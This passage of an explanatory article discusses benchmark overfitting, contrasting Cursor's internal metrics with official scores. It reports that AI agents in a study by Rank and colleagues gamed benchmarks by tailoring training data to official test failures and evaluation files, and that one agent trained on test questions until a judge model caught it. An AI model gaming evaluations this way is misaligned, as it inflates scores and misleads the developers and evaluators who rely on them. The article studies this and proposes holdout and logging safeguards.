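Cursor also tested whether an early internal measure predicts a later one. It trained a smaller Qwen model on code for three different lengths of time, then gave each version the same reinforcement learning. Versions that were better at predicting Cursor's own code earned higher rewards afterwards. Using the early measure to choose which model to train further could save a company a lot of money. But the evidence comes from three versions of one model, and the test doesn't show whether either measure predicts official scores.

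### When the official benchmark becomes a proxy

Every check in the official harness gives the developer information about the official tasks. Using it to repair an extractor does little harm, but a developer who reads the failed tasks and then writes training examples that resemble them has started training towards the benchmark.

Rank and colleagues saw AI agents quickly tailor training data to official benchmarks, which the agents could do because they had the official scoring script while fine-tuning their models. Claude Opus 4.6 looked up the numbers of the questions its model had failed on a function-calling benchmark and generated training data for those kinds of failure. Kimi K2.5 read the evaluation files of a health benchmark and wrote training examples to match its themes and marking criteria. Neither agent needed to copy a question. Rank and colleagues count both cases as contamination,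 alongside cruder ones in which agents trained on the test questions themselves. A human developer who reads official failures every week and adjusts the data each time does much the same thing more slowly.

The resulting scores can be real and still mean less than they seem to. In one of these experiments, GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma-3-4B to 89% on the function-call benchmark, while Google's own fine-tuned version of the same model scores 67%. Google had trained its version for general use, and the agent had spent up to ten hours on one benchmark. Rank and colleagues note that a model trained this way is more specialised and less general. (The same agent also trained on that benchmark's test questions in several runs. A judge model looked for this, and runs it caught received the untrained model's score.)

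The developer can protect the final measurement by splitting the official tasks at random and using one half for diagnosis and the other only for the final score. For HumanEval, this leaves 82 tasks for the final score, and the standard error of a 70% score rises from 3.6 points to 5.1. Where possible, it is better to diagnose on an older benchmark and keep a newer one for the final score. Cursor keeps replacing its internal tasks with harder ones, which also limits overfitting, but it must then rerun old models to compare scores across versions.

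It also helps to keep a record of every official run, including abandoned ones, and to publish the number of runs with the result. The same score is weaker evidence that the model will do well on tasks the developer hasn't seen when it comes from the thirtieth run, after 29 rounds of repairs, rather than the first.
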